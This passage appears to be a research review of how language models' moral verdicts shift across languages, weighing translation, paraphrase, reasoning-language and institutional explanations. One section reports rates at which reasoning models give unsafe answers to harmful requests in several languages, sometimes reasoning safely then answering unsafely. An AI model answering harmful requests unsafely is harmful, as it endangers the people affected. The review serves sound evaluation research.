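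This measure penalises decisiveness as well as disagreement. Suppose 70% of people choose the first option on all six preferences. A model that always sides with that majority has a misalignment of 0.73, whereas one that chooses at random scores 0.49 and is rated closer to people. People's shares are well below 100% because people disagree. The team ran each model at a setting that always produces its most probable answer, so its shares could fall between 0% and 100% only if its choices differed from one dilemma to another.

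Post-training also affects the scores. Newer models often refuse to choose between human lives, especially when the choice depends on gender. The team had each model complete a sentence that stopped just before naming whom the car should save, which reduced refusals but did not eliminate them. They also altered four models internally to make refusals less likely, and report that these versions' choices were closer to human preferences.

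### Whether low-resource languages fare worse

Jin and colleagues find no sign that models match people less well in languages with fewer speakers. For each model, they correlated its misalignment in each language with the number of people who speak that language. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B had misalignment scores of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in Icelandic.

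But the number of speakers is a poor substitute for the amount of training text. Icelandic, with fewer than half a million speakers, has much more online text per speaker than Bengali, which has more than 200 million. A few huge languages can also dominate a correlation with raw speaker numbers. A better test would use each language's share of the training text, or how well the model predicts the same sentences in each language.

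Poor comprehension can also lower the misalignment score. A model that doesn't understand a dilemma and answers at random moves towards 50% on every preference, which can bring it closer to the human averages.

The team's grouping of languages suggests that the model was guessing in some of them. They sorted the languages into four clusters based on Llama 3.1 70B's answers. In three, the model always saved people over pets. The fourth, in which it valued animals more, includes Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Maori, Somali, Tamil and Yoruba. The model saved people 87% of the time on average across all languages. If every language counts equally, that means it saved them only about half the time in this cluster, as it would by guessing. In another cluster, which includes Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Odia and Uyghur, it chose the fitter person about half the time. English shares a cluster with Chinese, Arabic,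 Hindi and Finnish, which is hard to explain by culture.

But confusion can't be the whole explanation. Dutch is in the same cluster as Amharic, and Swahili is in the same cluster as German. Llama 3.1 70B also gave the same answer 95.1% of the time when the order of the two groups was reversed, so it rarely chose by position. Still, its answers could have been purely random in about ten of the 107 languages without pulling that average below 95%.

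### How much rewording and translation matter

Verdicts can change even when the language stays the same. Jin and colleagues reworded the opening sentence of their dilemmas in five ways, without changing who was in the car's path, and tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. Any two versions produced the same answer 81% of the time, so rewording alone changed the answer about 19% of the time.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, models judging dilemmas translated from English gave different verdicts in English and Spanish 18% of the time, in English and Russian 20%, and in English and Chinese 21%. The models and dilemmas differ from those in the trolley study, so we can't subtract one study's figures from the other's. But without a rewording test on the same dilemmas, the 18% rate for English and Spanish doesn't show that the language had any effect.

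Oh and Demberg find in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that how a question presents its options distorted the results of earlier moral tests. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edit 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an online forum while keeping the moral conflict the same. If researchers made such edits within every language, multilingual studies would have the baseline they need.

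Translation is a separate problem, and the usual checks on it are rough. For the trolley dilemmas, online workers rated translations in 44 of the 107 languages, and 39 of those averaged at least 3 out of 5. Several languages, including Polish (2.26) and Amharic (2.00), had only one rater. English text compared with an English original should score 5, but it averaged 4.53, so the ratings are imprecise.

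*One Model, Many Morals* instead uses a model that turns sentences into vectors, and finds that translations of the same dilemma have similar vectors. This rules out gross translation failures, but "she refused to help" and "she was unable to help" would also have fairly similar vectors, although the first describes a wrong and the second perhaps doesn't.

### Judging models by their own speakers' answers

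The latest version of *One Model, Many Morals* tests 13 open models in six languages on four collections of dilemmas. Two come from English and one from Chinese, and the team machine-translated these into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, avoids translation by using 194 dilemmas written in each language, with answers from people who speak it.

The team asked the models to reason in the same language as the dilemma, so a change in the verdict could come from the language of either the question or the reasoning. They scored the answers with weighted F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that also accounts for the kinds of error. With two equally common answers, guessing scores about 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores about 0.33. The averages below for the Chinese-origin dilemmas come from the paper's scores for individual models.

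| Language | Native dilemmas, average | Native dilemmas, lowest and highest model | Chinese-origin dilemmas, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.41 to 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.35 to 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.79 | 0.37 |

English leads clearly on the native dilemmas. The paper presents this as evidence that English keeps its advantage even when speakers of each language supply the right answers, and that neither translation nor English labels can fully explain the advantage.

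The Hindi average combines very different scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.77 in English, 0.79 in Hindi and 0.90 in Arabic, but two other models scored only 0.13 in Hindi. That is far below the score of about 0.5 expected from a model that doesn't understand Hindi and guesses. A score that low requires something more systematic, such as almost always choosing the less common answer or failing to answer in the required format.

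Output format is a plausible cause of the gap because the models had to return their verdicts in a strict structure that a program could read. In the paper's example of an answer in each language, the Hindi response contained no usable verdict. On two question sets translated from English into Hindi, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 for justice and 0.13 for duties. The model can probably read Hindi, given its justice score. The two sets had different instructions, which may explain the difference in scores better than the moral content does. Publishing the share of unusable answers in each language would show how much of the gap comes from format.

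Comparisons across languages should also account for how much people disagree within each language. If Hindi speakers split almost evenly on many dilemmas, their majority answer is harder to predict than one that nearly everyone in the English group shares. Scoring a single annotator against the majority in each language would show how well a model could reasonably do.

On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, the paper reports that Russian prompts scored highest, at 0.51, ahead of English and Chinese. Averaging the individual scores, however, puts English slightly ahead, at 0.52. Guessing would do about as well, so the ranking means little. These results can't show that English keeps its advantage on Chinese moral questions, or that Chinese norms help a model answer in Chinese.

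### The reasons models give

Verdicts varied more across the six languages than explanations did. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to sort Qwen3.5-27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an action by its consequences for everyone's welfare, was the most common kind in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, at 38% to 56% of the total weight. In Hindi, reasoning from duties was the most common, at 38%.

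The similarity appears to support the route through English concepts, but part of it may reflect shared instructions. Some of the instructions named a theory. One prompt described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and another set out what an ethics of duty requires. The explanations also came from one model. An expert checked 40 of the classifications, all in English or Hindi, so we don't know how accurate they are in the other four languages.

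The team also tested whether models follow local values. The people who answered the native dilemmas had completed a moral foundations questionnaire, and the team checked whether these people's scores predicted the models' choices. Care scores did not predict the choices in any of the six languages. Fairness scores had opposite effects in English and Spanish, authority and sanctity scores predicted choices in Russian, and no foundation had a significant effect in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

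This is weak support for the idea that models learn the norms of each language's speakers, and the paper's interpretation is the same. However, a test with 194 dilemmas per language could easily miss a modest relationship. The test also lacks a human baseline. People's questionnaire scores may not predict their own choices in these dilemmas either, and if so, we can't expect the scores to predict a model's choices.

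A second analysis used 264,897 verdicts on translated dilemmas and measured the moral vocabulary in each. Care-related words made a "permissible" verdict more likely in four of the six languages. English, Russian and Chinese had the same overall pattern, in which words related to care and fairness made that verdict more likely and words related to the other three moral foundations made it less likely. This similarity is again more consistent with shared concepts than with local norms. However, the vocabulary lists were translated from English, and the Arabic list lost the most meaning when the team translated it back.

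### Tracing answers to training text

If models share moral concepts across languages, they might have learned them from the same documents or from different ones. The team examined this with OLMo-2-32B, a mostly English model with public training data. The search tool OLMoTrace finds phrases in an answer that appear word for word in that data.

Across 26,382 answers in English, about 3% of the words and word pieces matched. In the other languages, the share ranged from about 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. Most of the matches were in the reasoning, and about 1% were in the verdict. Right and wrong answers had the same share of matches. The paper concludes that the model generalises from many texts and rarely copies moral judgements.

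The low figure may partly reflect the search settings. The team capped the density of matches at 0.05 and reports an average density of 0.031. If both numbers measure the same thing, no answer could have had much more overlap than the average. The settings also limited how often a matched phrase could occur in the training data.

The matched pages were usually in the same language as the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). They seem odd sources of moral guidance. The most frequent match for Chinese answers was an essay-writing service's page about executives' self-interest. Several of the top pages for Arabic were English-language blogs on Middle Eastern politics. The top pages for English included a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management and an online debate about utilitarianism.

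None of this shows what caused a verdict. Two texts can share a stock phrase without one influencing the other, and a model can learn a norm from thousands of stories without ever repeating their wording. To establish cause, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the answers change, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese political news.

### Bribes, permits and unspoken institutions

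Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposes that a model's moral verdicts vary across languages with the institutions that speakers of each language have lived under. This explanation is more specific than "culture", which is too vague to predict which verdicts should differ. Bribing an official for a permit is plainly corrupt where permits are issued fairly, but people who can't get one any other way may see the bribe as a reasonable way to cope. If they write about it that way, a model trained on their language could absorb that judgement. Verdicts should then differ between languages on bribery and tax evasion, but much less on lying to a friend, which is no more acceptable when the courts are corrupt.

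Powdthavee tested six leading models in nine languages, from Danish, spoken where corruption is low, to Bengali, spoken where it is high. In the first study, Powdthavee asked about institutional issues directly, for example whether an informal payment to an official for a permit is acceptable. Across 48,128 ratings, the models' answers differed between languages no more on institutional questions than on personal ones, and the gap between two languages didn't reliably follow the difference between their countries' institutions.

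Powdthavee suggests that explicit words like these trigger a uniform response that the models learned in post-training. The second study therefore added versions that did not state the institutional problem. Its main preregistered prediction was that languages would diverge more on these ambiguous versions than on the explicit ones. They did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

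The ambiguous versions produced significantly more divergence than the personal dilemmas (p = 0.007), but the explicit versions did not (p = 0.142). This doesn't prove that ambiguity matters, because the direct comparison between ambiguous and explicit versions was not significant. The personal dilemmas also received lower ratings overall. If an act's ratings are close to 1 on a five-point scale in every language, they have less room to differ, whatever the institutions are like.

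The link with real institutions was weaker still. Powdthavee measured institutional distance using indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, and compared it with moral distance across all 36 pairs of languages. The correlation was 0.158 (p = 0.206) for the ambiguous versions and −0.277 for the explicit versions, although the correlation for the same kind of question was 0.376 in the first study. The results vary so much that the 0.158 is little evidence of a real effect.

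An exploratory analysis that excluded Chinese supported the hypothesis better. Prompts in Chinese and Danish produced almost the same ratings even though the countries' institutions differ the most in the sample, while Chinese and Hindi ratings differed sharply despite similar institutions. Powdthavee cites earlier work finding that models' answers in Chinese resemble Western opinion more than Chinese opinion, which would fit the route through English concepts. But Powdthavee singled out Chinese after seeing the data, so the pattern among the other eight languages needs to be tested in a new study. Hindi also fits the hypothesis imperfectly, because it produced the most permissive ratings even though Bengali comes from a country with a worse corruption score.

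### The baseline each explanation needs

A change of verdict between languages has at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Possible explanation | Baseline | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation error | The translated dilemma, put back into English by a careful translator | The changed verdict persists in English |
| Weaker comprehension | Questions with known answers, or a stated policy to apply, in the same language | The model makes more mistakes in that language |
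| Paraphrase noise | Several wordings of each dilemma within each language | Verdicts change as often within a language as between languages |
| Unstable questionnaire | Reordered options, reworded statements and scores relative to the model's average | Differences between languages shrink or reverse |
| Different norms | Answers from speakers of that language and from speakers of others | The model matches its own language's speakers best |

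For paraphrase noise, researchers can borrow the method that Mukherjee and colleagues used for random seeds:

excess flip rate = flip rate between two languages − average flip rate between rewordings within each

Suppose a model changes 24% of its verdicts between English and Hindi. If rewording the prompt within one language changes 14% of verdicts in English and 20% in Hindi, an average of 17%, only the remaining 7 points need another explanation. The two rewording rates also show that the model is less consistent in Hindi than in English.

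The last row needs people from several language communities. A model's German answers might be close to what Germans say only because they are close to what most people say. If the model has learned German norms, its German answers should match Germans better than they match Japanese people, and its Japanese answers should do the reverse. A misalignment score that compares each language only with its own speakers can't show this pattern.

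### Should a verdict be the same in every language?

Even a perfect measurement of how verdicts differ across languages wouldn't settle whether they should differ. One view is that the language of a question is morally irrelevant, so a person who writes in Hindi shouldn't be judged more harshly than one who describes the same act in the same circumstances in English. *One Model, Many Morals* lists such differences among the faults of current models.

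Others worry that a model trained mostly on English text could give consistent verdicts across languages by applying English speakers' norms to everyone. Agarwal and colleagues argue that no universal ranking of values exists, so any attempt to build one fixed set of values into a model will fail.

*One Model, Many Morals* criticises models for judging the same case differently in different languages, but also for using ethical theories that don't fit the local culture. A model can't avoid both criticisms when communities disagree, for example when most Hindi speakers and most English speakers resolve a dilemma in opposite ways.

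Jin and colleagues warn that matching a culture's preferences more closely may or may not be desirable, because developers could perpetuate harmful or parochial ones. Their dilemmas include a car that must hit either an executive or a homeless person. Few people would want the car to become more likely to hit the homeless person because a survey in its owner's language favoured the executive.

Powdthavee's example is a stronger argument for letting verdicts vary by language, because the facts differ as well as the opinions. Evading a tax that pays for hospitals differs morally from evading one that officials steal. But those facts depend on the place, which language doesn't reliably indicate. A Bengali speaker in London deals with British tax inspectors, so a model that inferred corrupt institutions from the language alone would give that person bad advice. A model that is consistent across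 languages could do better by asking where the person lives.

Agarwal and colleagues propose something similar for values. The people who deploy or use a model would state which principles take priority, and the model would reason from those. Its verdicts could then differ between communities for reasons that everyone can see and dispute. This only works if the model applies a stated principle equally well in every language. In their test, GPT-4 applied the principle correctly 93.3% of the time in English and 62.7% in Hindi.

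## Separating the language of the question from the language of the reasoning

Translating a dilemma usually changes both the language the model reads and the language it reasons in before giving a verdict. In the paternity-test dilemma, the verdict went against the parents in English and in their favour in Chinese, but that comparison can't show whether reading in Chinese or reasoning in Chinese made the difference. Li, Kang and De Bie separated the two effects by also testing mismatched combinations, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning.

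### Four combinations of English and Chinese

The study used more than 800 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese moral test. Language models translated each set into the other language. The judging models then decided whether the person telling the story had acted wrongly. One sentence in the prompt set the reasoning language, and the rest of the instructions stayed the same. Thirteen models judged the dilemmas entirely in English and entirely in Chinese, and nine of them completed all four combinations of question language and reasoning language.

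The team measured how far a model's condemnation rate moves when one language changes and the other stays fixed:

input effect = ½ × (|EE − CE| + |EC − CC|)

reasoning effect = ½ × (|EE − EC| + |CE − CC|)

Each pair of letters stands for a condemnation rate. The first letter gives the story's language and the second gives the reasoning language. The rates below are invented.

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
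|---|---|---|
| English story | 45% | 37% |
| Chinese story | 43% | 34% |

Changing the story's language moves the rate by 2 points when the model reasons in English and 3 points when it reasons in Chinese, an average input effect of 2.5 points. Changing the reasoning language moves the rate by 8 or 9 points, depending on the story's language, an average reasoning effect of 8.5 points. An ordinary comparison, which changes both languages at once, would show only the fall from 45% to 34%.

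### How far each language moves the average

Across the nine models, the reasoning effect averaged 7.2 points on the Reddit set and 6.9 on the Chinese set, while the input effect averaged 3.5 and 3.3. Chinese reasoning generally made verdicts more lenient. The models were already more lenient than the forum's own users, who condemned 53.6% of the Reddit posters, compared with an average of 39.6% across all 13 models.

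These averages don't match the paper's table of condemnation rates for each model. Applying the formulas to the table gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 points and an input effect of 7.2 on the Reddit set, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese set. In the Reddit entries for English stories, Grok's condemnation rate rises by 19.2 points when only the reasoning language changes, but the paper reports that this change flipped just 12.0% of Grok's verdicts. A rate can't move by more than the share of verdicts that change, so some of the Reddit entries must be wrong or cover different dilemmas. Reasoning language has the larger average effect in both the reported and recalculated averages, but the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

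The average also depends heavily on a few models. The team repeated the Reddit experiment on eight models, using Google Translate to produce the Chinese stories, and found an average reasoning effect of 7.8 points and an average input effect of 3.4. The reasoning effect was 27.9 points for Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, 10.4 for DeepSeek and 7.7 for NVIDIA's Nemotron. The other five models had reasoning effects between 2.4 and 4.6 points, close to their input effects. Two of those five, Qwen and GLM, also come from Chinese companies, so the developer's country doesn't predict which models are sensitive to the reasoning language.

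### Why the flips tell a different story

The difference between input language and reasoning language mostly disappears when the measure is the share of individual verdicts that each one flips. Averaging the paper's flip rates over the nine models gives 18.3% for input language and 17.8% for reasoning language on the Reddit set, and 16.1% and 13.1% on the Chinese set. Claude had a larger gap on the Chinese set, where changing the input language flipped 17.1% of its verdicts and changing the reasoning language flipped 10.1%.

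The two results are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The team compared 13,017 pairs of Reddit verdicts in which only the reasoning language differed. The verdict changed in 19.3% of the pairs, and 67.9% of those changes went from condemning to not condemning. In every 100 pairs, about 13 verdicts became more lenient and six became harsher, a net shift of seven points towards leniency.

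Changing the input language flipped verdicts more evenly in both directions. If 18 verdicts in 100 change and the rate moves by only 3.5 points, roughly 11 must go one way and seven the other. The direction also differed between models. In a regression pooling all the models, reasoning in Chinese made condemnation significantly less likely on both sets of dilemmas, while presenting the stories in Chinese had no significant overall effect.

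On a single dilemma, switching the language of the story is about as likely to change the model's answer as switching the language of the reasoning. A developer who checks only average condemnation rates would miss most of these changed answers.

But many of the input flips may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording and have little to do with language. Jin and colleagues found that rewording the opening of a trolley problem changed about 19% of answers within the same language. Li and colleagues ran each prompt once, always taking the most probable output, and did not reword the stories within each language. Sensitivity to wording is a weaker explanation for the lean towards leniency, because random answers would push a condemnation rate of 40% up towards 50%.

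The same dilemmas tended to be unstable under both changes. Li and colleagues estimated the overlap at about half of the unstable verdicts on the Reddit set, but they based this on overall flip rates rather than a count of individual dilemmas.

### Changed severity and changed priorities

A model can become more lenient either by applying the same moral concerns with a higher threshold for blame or by giving more weight to concerns that favour the person it is judging. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these using moral foundations.

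Five language models rated how the author of each story treated each foundation, from +2 for the main principle guiding the author to −2 for a principle the author acted against. The team used the median ratings to predict each model's verdicts in each language combination:

log-odds of condemning = severity + (weight of care × care rating) + (weight of loyalty × loyalty rating) + …

The first term shows how readily the model condemns before the ratings are counted, and the weights show how much each foundation matters. The team gave family authority and institutional authority separate weights, because the Reddit posts mostly concern families and the Chinese dilemmas more often involve workplaces and public rules.

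Ernie shows the clearest change in severity. On the English Reddit stories, its severity term fell from 0.218 when it reasoned in English to −0.729 when it reasoned in Chinese. If the foundations didn't affect the verdict, it would condemn about 55% of authors when reasoning in English and 33% when reasoning in Chinese. Its weight for care barely changed, from −0.759 to −0.753.

Across models, the ranking of the weights was similar in English and Chinese, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88 and no model below 0.82. Li and colleagues conclude that language changes how harshly models judge more than what they prioritise, and suggest that recalibration might correct the difference in harshness without retraining a model's values. *One Model, Many Morals* similarly reports that models' written reasoning draws on the same broad set of foundations in each language, with the largest variation towards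 the end.

The evidence for stable priorities is strongest for care. Its weight is usually around −1, far larger than those for purity or family authority, so its rank would stay the same even if several smaller weights changed. The five rating models also agreed most on care and least on purity. When two bilingual team members rated 40 difficult cases, their average ratings were usually within one point of the models' median, but the two sets of ratings ranked the cases quite differently on equality and proportionality.

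The reasons a model gives for a particular verdict can also change while its average weights stay stable. In one Chinese dilemma, the administrator of a discussion site deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. In English, the model condemned the deletions because they suppressed other views. In Chinese, it approved because the administrator meant to keep order, and added that social media management in China emphasises a "clean cyberspace". The team selected this case for its large shift. The languages of the question and the reasoning also changed together, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning language.

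### Instructions that also assign a persona

The sentence that set the reasoning language also assigned the model a native speaker's identity. The Chinese version read, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese," and the English version did the same for English. A model given the Chinese version could respond by imitating the answer it predicts a Chinese person would give.

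Some explanations fit that reading. In a Reddit post, a couple who lost their apartment because of medical debts stay with the wife's sister, who asks them to stop showering together. The Chinese answer favored the hosts, partly because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the English version of the story suggests that the family is Chinese.

The team tested this explanation on 30 stories with three models. It replaced the persona with "Answer in Chinese, but do not change your moral standards" and an instruction to apply the same principles as in English. The share of verdicts that differed from English fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. These reductions amount to about four verdicts for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude, too few to establish how much of the effect comes from the persona.

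Li and colleagues also argue that a persona can't be the whole explanation because Ernie's verdicts often changed with the story's language while the reasoning stayed in Chinese. That shows that the input language has an effect, but it doesn't explain the effect of the reasoning language.

### Models that ignored the reasoning instruction

When told to reason in Chinese about English stories, models did so in 98% to 100% of cases, but several did not reliably reason in English about Chinese stories. DeepSeek and Grok followed that instruction roughly three-quarters of the time. Ernie followed it for 37% of the Reddit stories and none of the Chinese set.

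Ernie condemned the author in 43.6% of the Chinese stories when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If Ernie never obeyed the instruction to reason in English, it reasoned in Chinese both times, so the language of the reasoning can't explain the 12-point gap. The instruction itself, or the language of the final explanation, is a more likely cause. This matters for the headline result because Ernie contributes more to the average reasoning effect than any other model.

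Among the six models that followed the instruction at least 94% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect was 3.5, so the reasoning effect was still larger but no longer twice as large. The ratio was about 1.5 for these models and 3.4 for the other three.

Uneven compliance with an instruction to reason in a particular language would be a bigger problem in languages with less training text. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews work showing that models follow a language instruction far more reliably in their final answer than in the reasoning before it. It attributes this gap to difficulty sustaining long reasoning in the requested language.

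### Shorter reasoning and freer translations

The models' Chinese reasoning contained about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, but most of that difference probably comes from the script. Chinese needs only about a third as many characters as English to say the same thing, judging by the byte counts of equivalent sentences. By this rough estimate, the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter shorter in content. Lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations, so less deliberation might explain some of the leniency. Comparing reasoning of equal length, or asking for a verdict with no reasoning, would test this.

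Translation errors are a smaller threat to the reasoning effect than to the input effect, because the story stays the same when only the reasoning language changes. The translations used to measure the input effect may have changed more than the language. The team asked for natural, colloquial, culturally adapted versions, and in one post about shopping for a barbecue smoker, YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. That change could reasonably lead a model to treat the people in the post as living in China.

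Two native Chinese speakers reviewed a sample of the translations and found that they preserved the moral framing. Moral foundation ratings of the original and translated stories correlated at 0.89 for the Reddit set and 0.83 for the Chinese set. In the repeat with Google Translate, the effect of the reasoning language was still about twice that of the input language. But the average fall in condemnation from all-English to all-Chinese conditions was 2.6 points, down from 5.6. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether translation contributed to the original shift.

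The experiment used only one pair of languages, so it can't show whether the effect is specific to Chinese. These models might be more lenient whenever they reason in a language other than English, or whenever the story and the reasoning are in different languages. A study with Hindi, Arabic and Japanese could distinguish these possibilities if it also included pairs without English.

### Harmful requests and reasoning in eight languages

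Other researchers have tested more reasoning languages, though not with moral dilemmas of this kind. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided the persona problem by writing the first words of the model's reasoning in the desired language and letting the model continue. Without those opening words, the models reasoned mostly in English or Chinese regardless of the user's language. Two of the larger ones reasoned in one language and answered in another more than 90% of the time. If a study only translates its prompts, the model may therefore still reason in English, and the results would mainly reflect the input language.

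The team tested four reasoning models on harmful requests, with these average shares of unsafe answers.

| Language of the request | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the request's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The reasoning language changed the rate by one point or less in every language except Russian. The rate varied far more with the language of the request, even when all the reasoning was in English. Tam and colleagues' claim that reasoning outside English and Chinese reduces toxicity holds for two of their models in some languages, but these averages don't support it as a general rule.

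Poor reasoning can also look like a change of values. On mathematics problems in Swahili, the models got 57.4% right when they reasoned in English and 25.9% when they reasoned in Swahili. On problems in Chinese, reasoning in Chinese instead of English lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. So the leniency Li and colleagues found is unlikely to come from a general inability to reason in Chinese, but a similar result in Swahili would be much harder to interpret.

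Replacing the reasoning had little effect in another safety study. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, gave two models harmful requests in six languages and replaced their reasoning with the reasoning produced for the English version of each request. The average rate of unsafe answers fell by 0.06 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.42 for a Gemma 4 model. In Nepali, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers 27.6% of the time with its original reasoning and 27.9% with the replacement. Much of the original reasoning was already in English, so the experiment mainly tested whether better reasoning would help. The models sometimes reasoned safely and then answered unsafely, especially in languages with less available text.

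The difference between harmful requests and dilemmas could explain the contrast with Li and colleagues' results. Refusing a harmful request depends largely on a trained response to danger, whereas judging whether a sister was rude requires weighing reasons, so the model's written reasoning may have more influence on that judgment.

### Value questions and cultural knowledge

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, kept the question and answer in English and varied only the reasoning language. They asked four models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, 15 times each. They scored the diversity of the answers from 0, when every answer is the same, to 100, when the answers are spread as evenly as possible.

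Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 for the spread of its answers when it reasoned in English. Translating the question into 15 languages raised the score to 52.0, and keeping the question in English while reasoning in those 15 languages raised it to 59.0. In all four models, changing the reasoning language widened the spread more than translating the question did. This agrees with Li and colleagues' ranking of the two factors, but the score doesn't measure whether the answers moved towards the values of each language's speakers, and less reliable reasoning in some languages could also widen the spread.

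Written reasoning doesn't always influence value choices much. *GYROval* (2026) presents models with value conflicts as short scenarios. Turning reasoning on or off left 90% to 97% of the models' choices unchanged, and asking in Russian instead of English also made little difference. An earlier study by the same team found larger language effects with single attitude questions, which the team considers more sensitive to incidental wording.

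Choosing the reasoning language may have clearer benefits for cultural knowledge. *x1* (2026) reports that the gap between languages in mathematics shrinks as models get larger, but reasoning in the language associated with a culture still helps on questions about that culture. Tam and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains, averaging 2.9 points in Oceania and 1.0 in southern Europe. Neither result concerns moral standards.

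*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) offers dilemmas that could support a better moral test. The team adapted 345 English situations to five other languages and their cultures. For example, the Korean version replaces Amazon with a Korean technology company. Each question asks for a judgement from the viewpoint of a character whose stated values determine the correct answer. The team also trained models to reason more often in the user's language, and the models' scores rose. But the training also taught them to use moral theories, so the gain can't be attributed to language alone. Running the same questions with reasoning in English and in the question's language would show whether a change of verdict is an error.

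### What this means for tokenizers and training text

Li and colleagues never changed a model's tokenizer or training text, so their experiment can't measure the effect of either. But when only the reasoning language changes, the tokenizer splits the story the same way, so badly split words in the dilemma can't explain the shift towards leniency. The tokenizer still affects the reasoning text, but modern tokenizers handle Chinese efficiently, and poor splitting should cause scattered errors more than a consistent shift in one direction. The judgments that flipped when the input language changed are scattered enough to fit that prediction, but they fit ordinary sensitivity to wording just as well.

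If norms learned from Chinese text caused the lean, switching to Chinese should have moved the models' verdicts closer to those of Chinese speakers. On the Chinese dilemmas, where the human baseline was 50% condemnation, all 13 models were already below the baseline in English, and 12 moved further from it when the question and the reasoning were both in Chinese. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because the baseline doesn't come from a representative sample of Chinese speakers.

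We would expect stable priorities if models use largely the same moral concepts in both languages. The change in severity must then come from elsewhere, and post-training is a reasonable candidate because it shapes tone and willingness to criticise. Researchers could test this by running all four combinations on the same model before and after post-training. Models without post-training often ignore instructions about language, but Tam and colleagues' method of writing the first few words of the reasoning could work for them too.

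## How models represent emotions across languages

Many moral dilemmas depend on feelings, such as whether a remark was humiliating or an apology sincere. If a model uses largely the same moral concepts in English and Chinese, it may also use the same emotion concepts. Researchers examining activations find that models represent emotions similarly across languages, with some differences that seem language-specific. But part of the similarity may come from how the studies define and measure emotion.

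### Reading emotion from activations

One method looks for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, the company that makes it. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then calculated:

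emotion vector = average activation for stories about that emotion − average activation across all the emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that were common in neutral text. The main axis along which the vectors differed correlated with people's ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is (0.81). Another axis correlated with ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is (0.66). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to prefer that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely.

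Researchers also use probes, which are simple predictors trained to recover a property, such as a word's valence, from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break activations into thousands of features, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Researchers can also build networks of emotion words by linking those with similar vectors, then compare these networks between languages.

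Word associations alone can produce much of this structure. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with static word vectors, which reflect which words tend to occur near each other and ignore context. These vectors could identify the emotion in stories that never named it. In Anthropic's example for "desperate", a man faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, all events that often appear near the word in text. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word vectors to show a similar arrangement of emotions.

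Other results are harder to explain by word association. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user reported taking 1,000 in an otherwise identical message.

### Predicting Chinese ratings from English features

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B represent emotions in English and Chinese. For each of 26 emotions, they collected up to ten words that people associate with it, such as *joyful* for joy, and listed the features those words activated.

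The team then used features to predict people's ratings of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. Predictors trained on ratings in one language also worked on words in the other, but less well than on words in the same language. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. Features that emotion words activated in both languages predicted ratings about as well as the full set, while features they activated in neither language did worse.

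The shared features may not be specific to emotion. In one layer of Gemma, the English emotion words activated 8,249 of the 16,384 features, or about half. The Chinese words activated 7,947, including 5,662 that the English words also activated. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 4,000. Features that respond to many kinds of words could account for part of the overlap beyond that. Comparing English and Chinese words for furniture would show how much features overlap without emotion.

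The prediction across languages has a similar problem because it used only words found in both sets of ratings. If the predictor was trained on *funeral* and tested on the Chinese word for funeral, it could succeed because the model gives translations similar features. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they kept translations of the training words out of the test set. If they did not, the result is good evidence of shared word meanings but weaker evidence of a shared representation of emotion.

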